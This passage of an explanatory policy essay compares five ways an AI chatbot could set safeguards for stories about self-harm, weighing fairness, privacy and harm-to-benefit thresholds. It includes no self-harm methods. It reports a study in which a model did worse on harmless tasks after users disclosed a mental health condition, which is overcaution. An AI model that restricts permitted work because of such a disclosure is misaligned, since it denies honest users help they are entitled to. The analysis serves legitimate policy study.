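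Judging people by diagnosis or background raises a fairness problem. In the million-adult example, all flagged users would face the same restrictions, although 89 percent of them would not need hospital treatment for self-harm that year. Blocking sensitive stories for everyone with depression could also keep hopeful stories from patients who seem to benefit from them.

Defenders could answer that age limits are group rules too, since many 17-year-olds could cope with content that some adults could not. But an age limit applies to everyone for the same number of years, while a diagnosis may stay in a profile for decades. The memoir writer also can't prove her resilience with a document, as an adult can prove their age.

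Collecting the evidence for a score would intrude on far more people than it helped. To find resilient users, a company would have to analyze the health and moods of millions of people, most of whom will never ask for a graphic story about self-harm. In its 2025 statement on teenagers, OpenAI compares conversations with an AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and argues that they deserve similar protection. Assessing only people who apply for the looser version would be fairer, but applicants may have a higher q than the general population. If they do, figures for the average adult would make the looser version look safer than it is.

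Users who honestly disclose a mental health condition may also get worse help with harmless tasks. Yildirim found that adding a short personal description and a mental health disclosure lowered GPT-5.2's average score on benign tasks from 62.3 to 51.9 percent, with more than half of the drop coming from the ordinary description. In a smaller test on three models, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect as a mental health disclosure, so the effect may be partly specific to mental health.

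A system could reduce this penalty if it responded to a disclosure mainly by adding something, such as a question about what the person wants from the story, and reserved stricter limits for clear signs of present danger. The memoir writer would then lose nothing by mentioning her past, so she would be more likely to tell the truth about it.

### Five designs, four users

The table compares five designs on the same request for a story about self-harm. The default version depicts self-harm without graphic injuries. The stricter version leaves out the act but can still discuss distress and recovery, and the looser one adds graphic detail. No version includes methods. The four cases are the novelist when he is well, the novelist when he is hiding a crisis, the bereaved father, and the fifteen-year-old who entered an adult birth date.

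| Design | Novelist, well | Novelist, hiding a crisis | Bereaved father | Fifteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Tightening only | Default, unless wrongly flagged | Default, unless flagged | Default, or stricter if his grief looks like danger | Default until the system detects her age or distress |
| User-chosen limits | Looser, if he chooses it | Whatever he chose, perhaps looser | Stricter, if he wants to avoid the scene | Whatever she chose, perhaps looser |
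| Adjustment within the conversation | Default | Default, or stricter if he says how he feels | Default or stricter, depending on what he says he wants | Stricter, if she answers honestly |
| Loosening by inferred resilience | Looser | Looser, if his profile looks healthy | Default, if his bereavement lowers his score | Looser, if she seems to be a healthy adult |

One rule for all users is the easiest design to explain and test. It requires no private information and gives users no reason to lie. Its quality depends entirely on the default, which a company can improve for everybody, as the clinicians' protocol improved answers without any label. Some critics think the adult default should be stricter. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can turn off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That argument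 is strong for features adults don't value, but weaker for fiction, where a stricter rule would take away something many adults want.

The main weakness of a single rule is that it gives the girl the adult story. Tightening safeguards for flagged users can help if the system notices her age or distress. It is also the best use of a weak predictor, because a flag is more informative than a clearance. But it can wrongly restrict people like the father and the memoir writer, so a flag should change how the system depicts self-harm without ending the conversation.

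Letting users choose their own limits respects their autonomy better than relying on any score. If adults have the right to take risks with their own reading, that right does not depend on whether software rates them as resilient. The researchers who built the personalized image generator also prefer settings that users choose. But people sometimes seek out content to hurt themselves. A company could apply a stricter setting immediately but wait a day before removing one, which would give many short crises time to pass. The delay would not help someone who had chosen the looser setting long before the crisis.

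Adjusting safeguards within the conversation comes closest to what users and professionals asked for in *Beyond the Single Turn*. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. One professional described how clinicians ask about plans, intent and earlier attempts, and raise their level of concern depending on the answers. Professionals also suggested offering a choice of services instead of a single crisis number. Asking the father whether he wants to include his daughter's death would improve his story even if he is in no danger. This approach requires extra questions, and the novelist in crisis can still say that he is fine.

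When the novelist is well, relaxing safeguards for users the system judges resilient helps him more than any other design. It is also the only design in which a mistake by the system gives more graphic content to a person in crisis who did not ask for it. User-chosen limits can also expose a person in crisis to this content, but only if that person chose the looser setting.

OpenAI's proposed standards for teenagers would have AI systems use the under-18 version whenever a user's age is in doubt, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). A similar rule for resilience would keep the default safeguards for anyone whose resilience was in doubt, which is nearly everyone given today's evidence.

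### When a resilience judgment would be worth using

If the looser version seriously harms very few people in the whole population, a company can offer it to all adults and doesn't need to judge anyone. If it harms too many even among cleared users, the company should not offer it to them either. A resilience judgment is useful only between these extremes, when the ratio of harm to benefit satisfies:

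1 ÷ q for everyone < h ÷ b < 1 ÷ q for cleared users

With the stand-in figures, that range is 67 to 124. A test that cut the cleared users' share to a tenth of the average would widen the range to between 67 and 667, but the pooled models are far less accurate than that.

A company that wanted to try this should first estimate q for the content, using trials that begin with restrictions or with content expected to help. It should then show, in users whose data it had not used to build the test, that the looser version harms cleared users less often than others. The extra benefit over the default would have to be large enough to fall within the range, and the company would need to show that letting users choose their own settings could not provide the same benefit with less risk.
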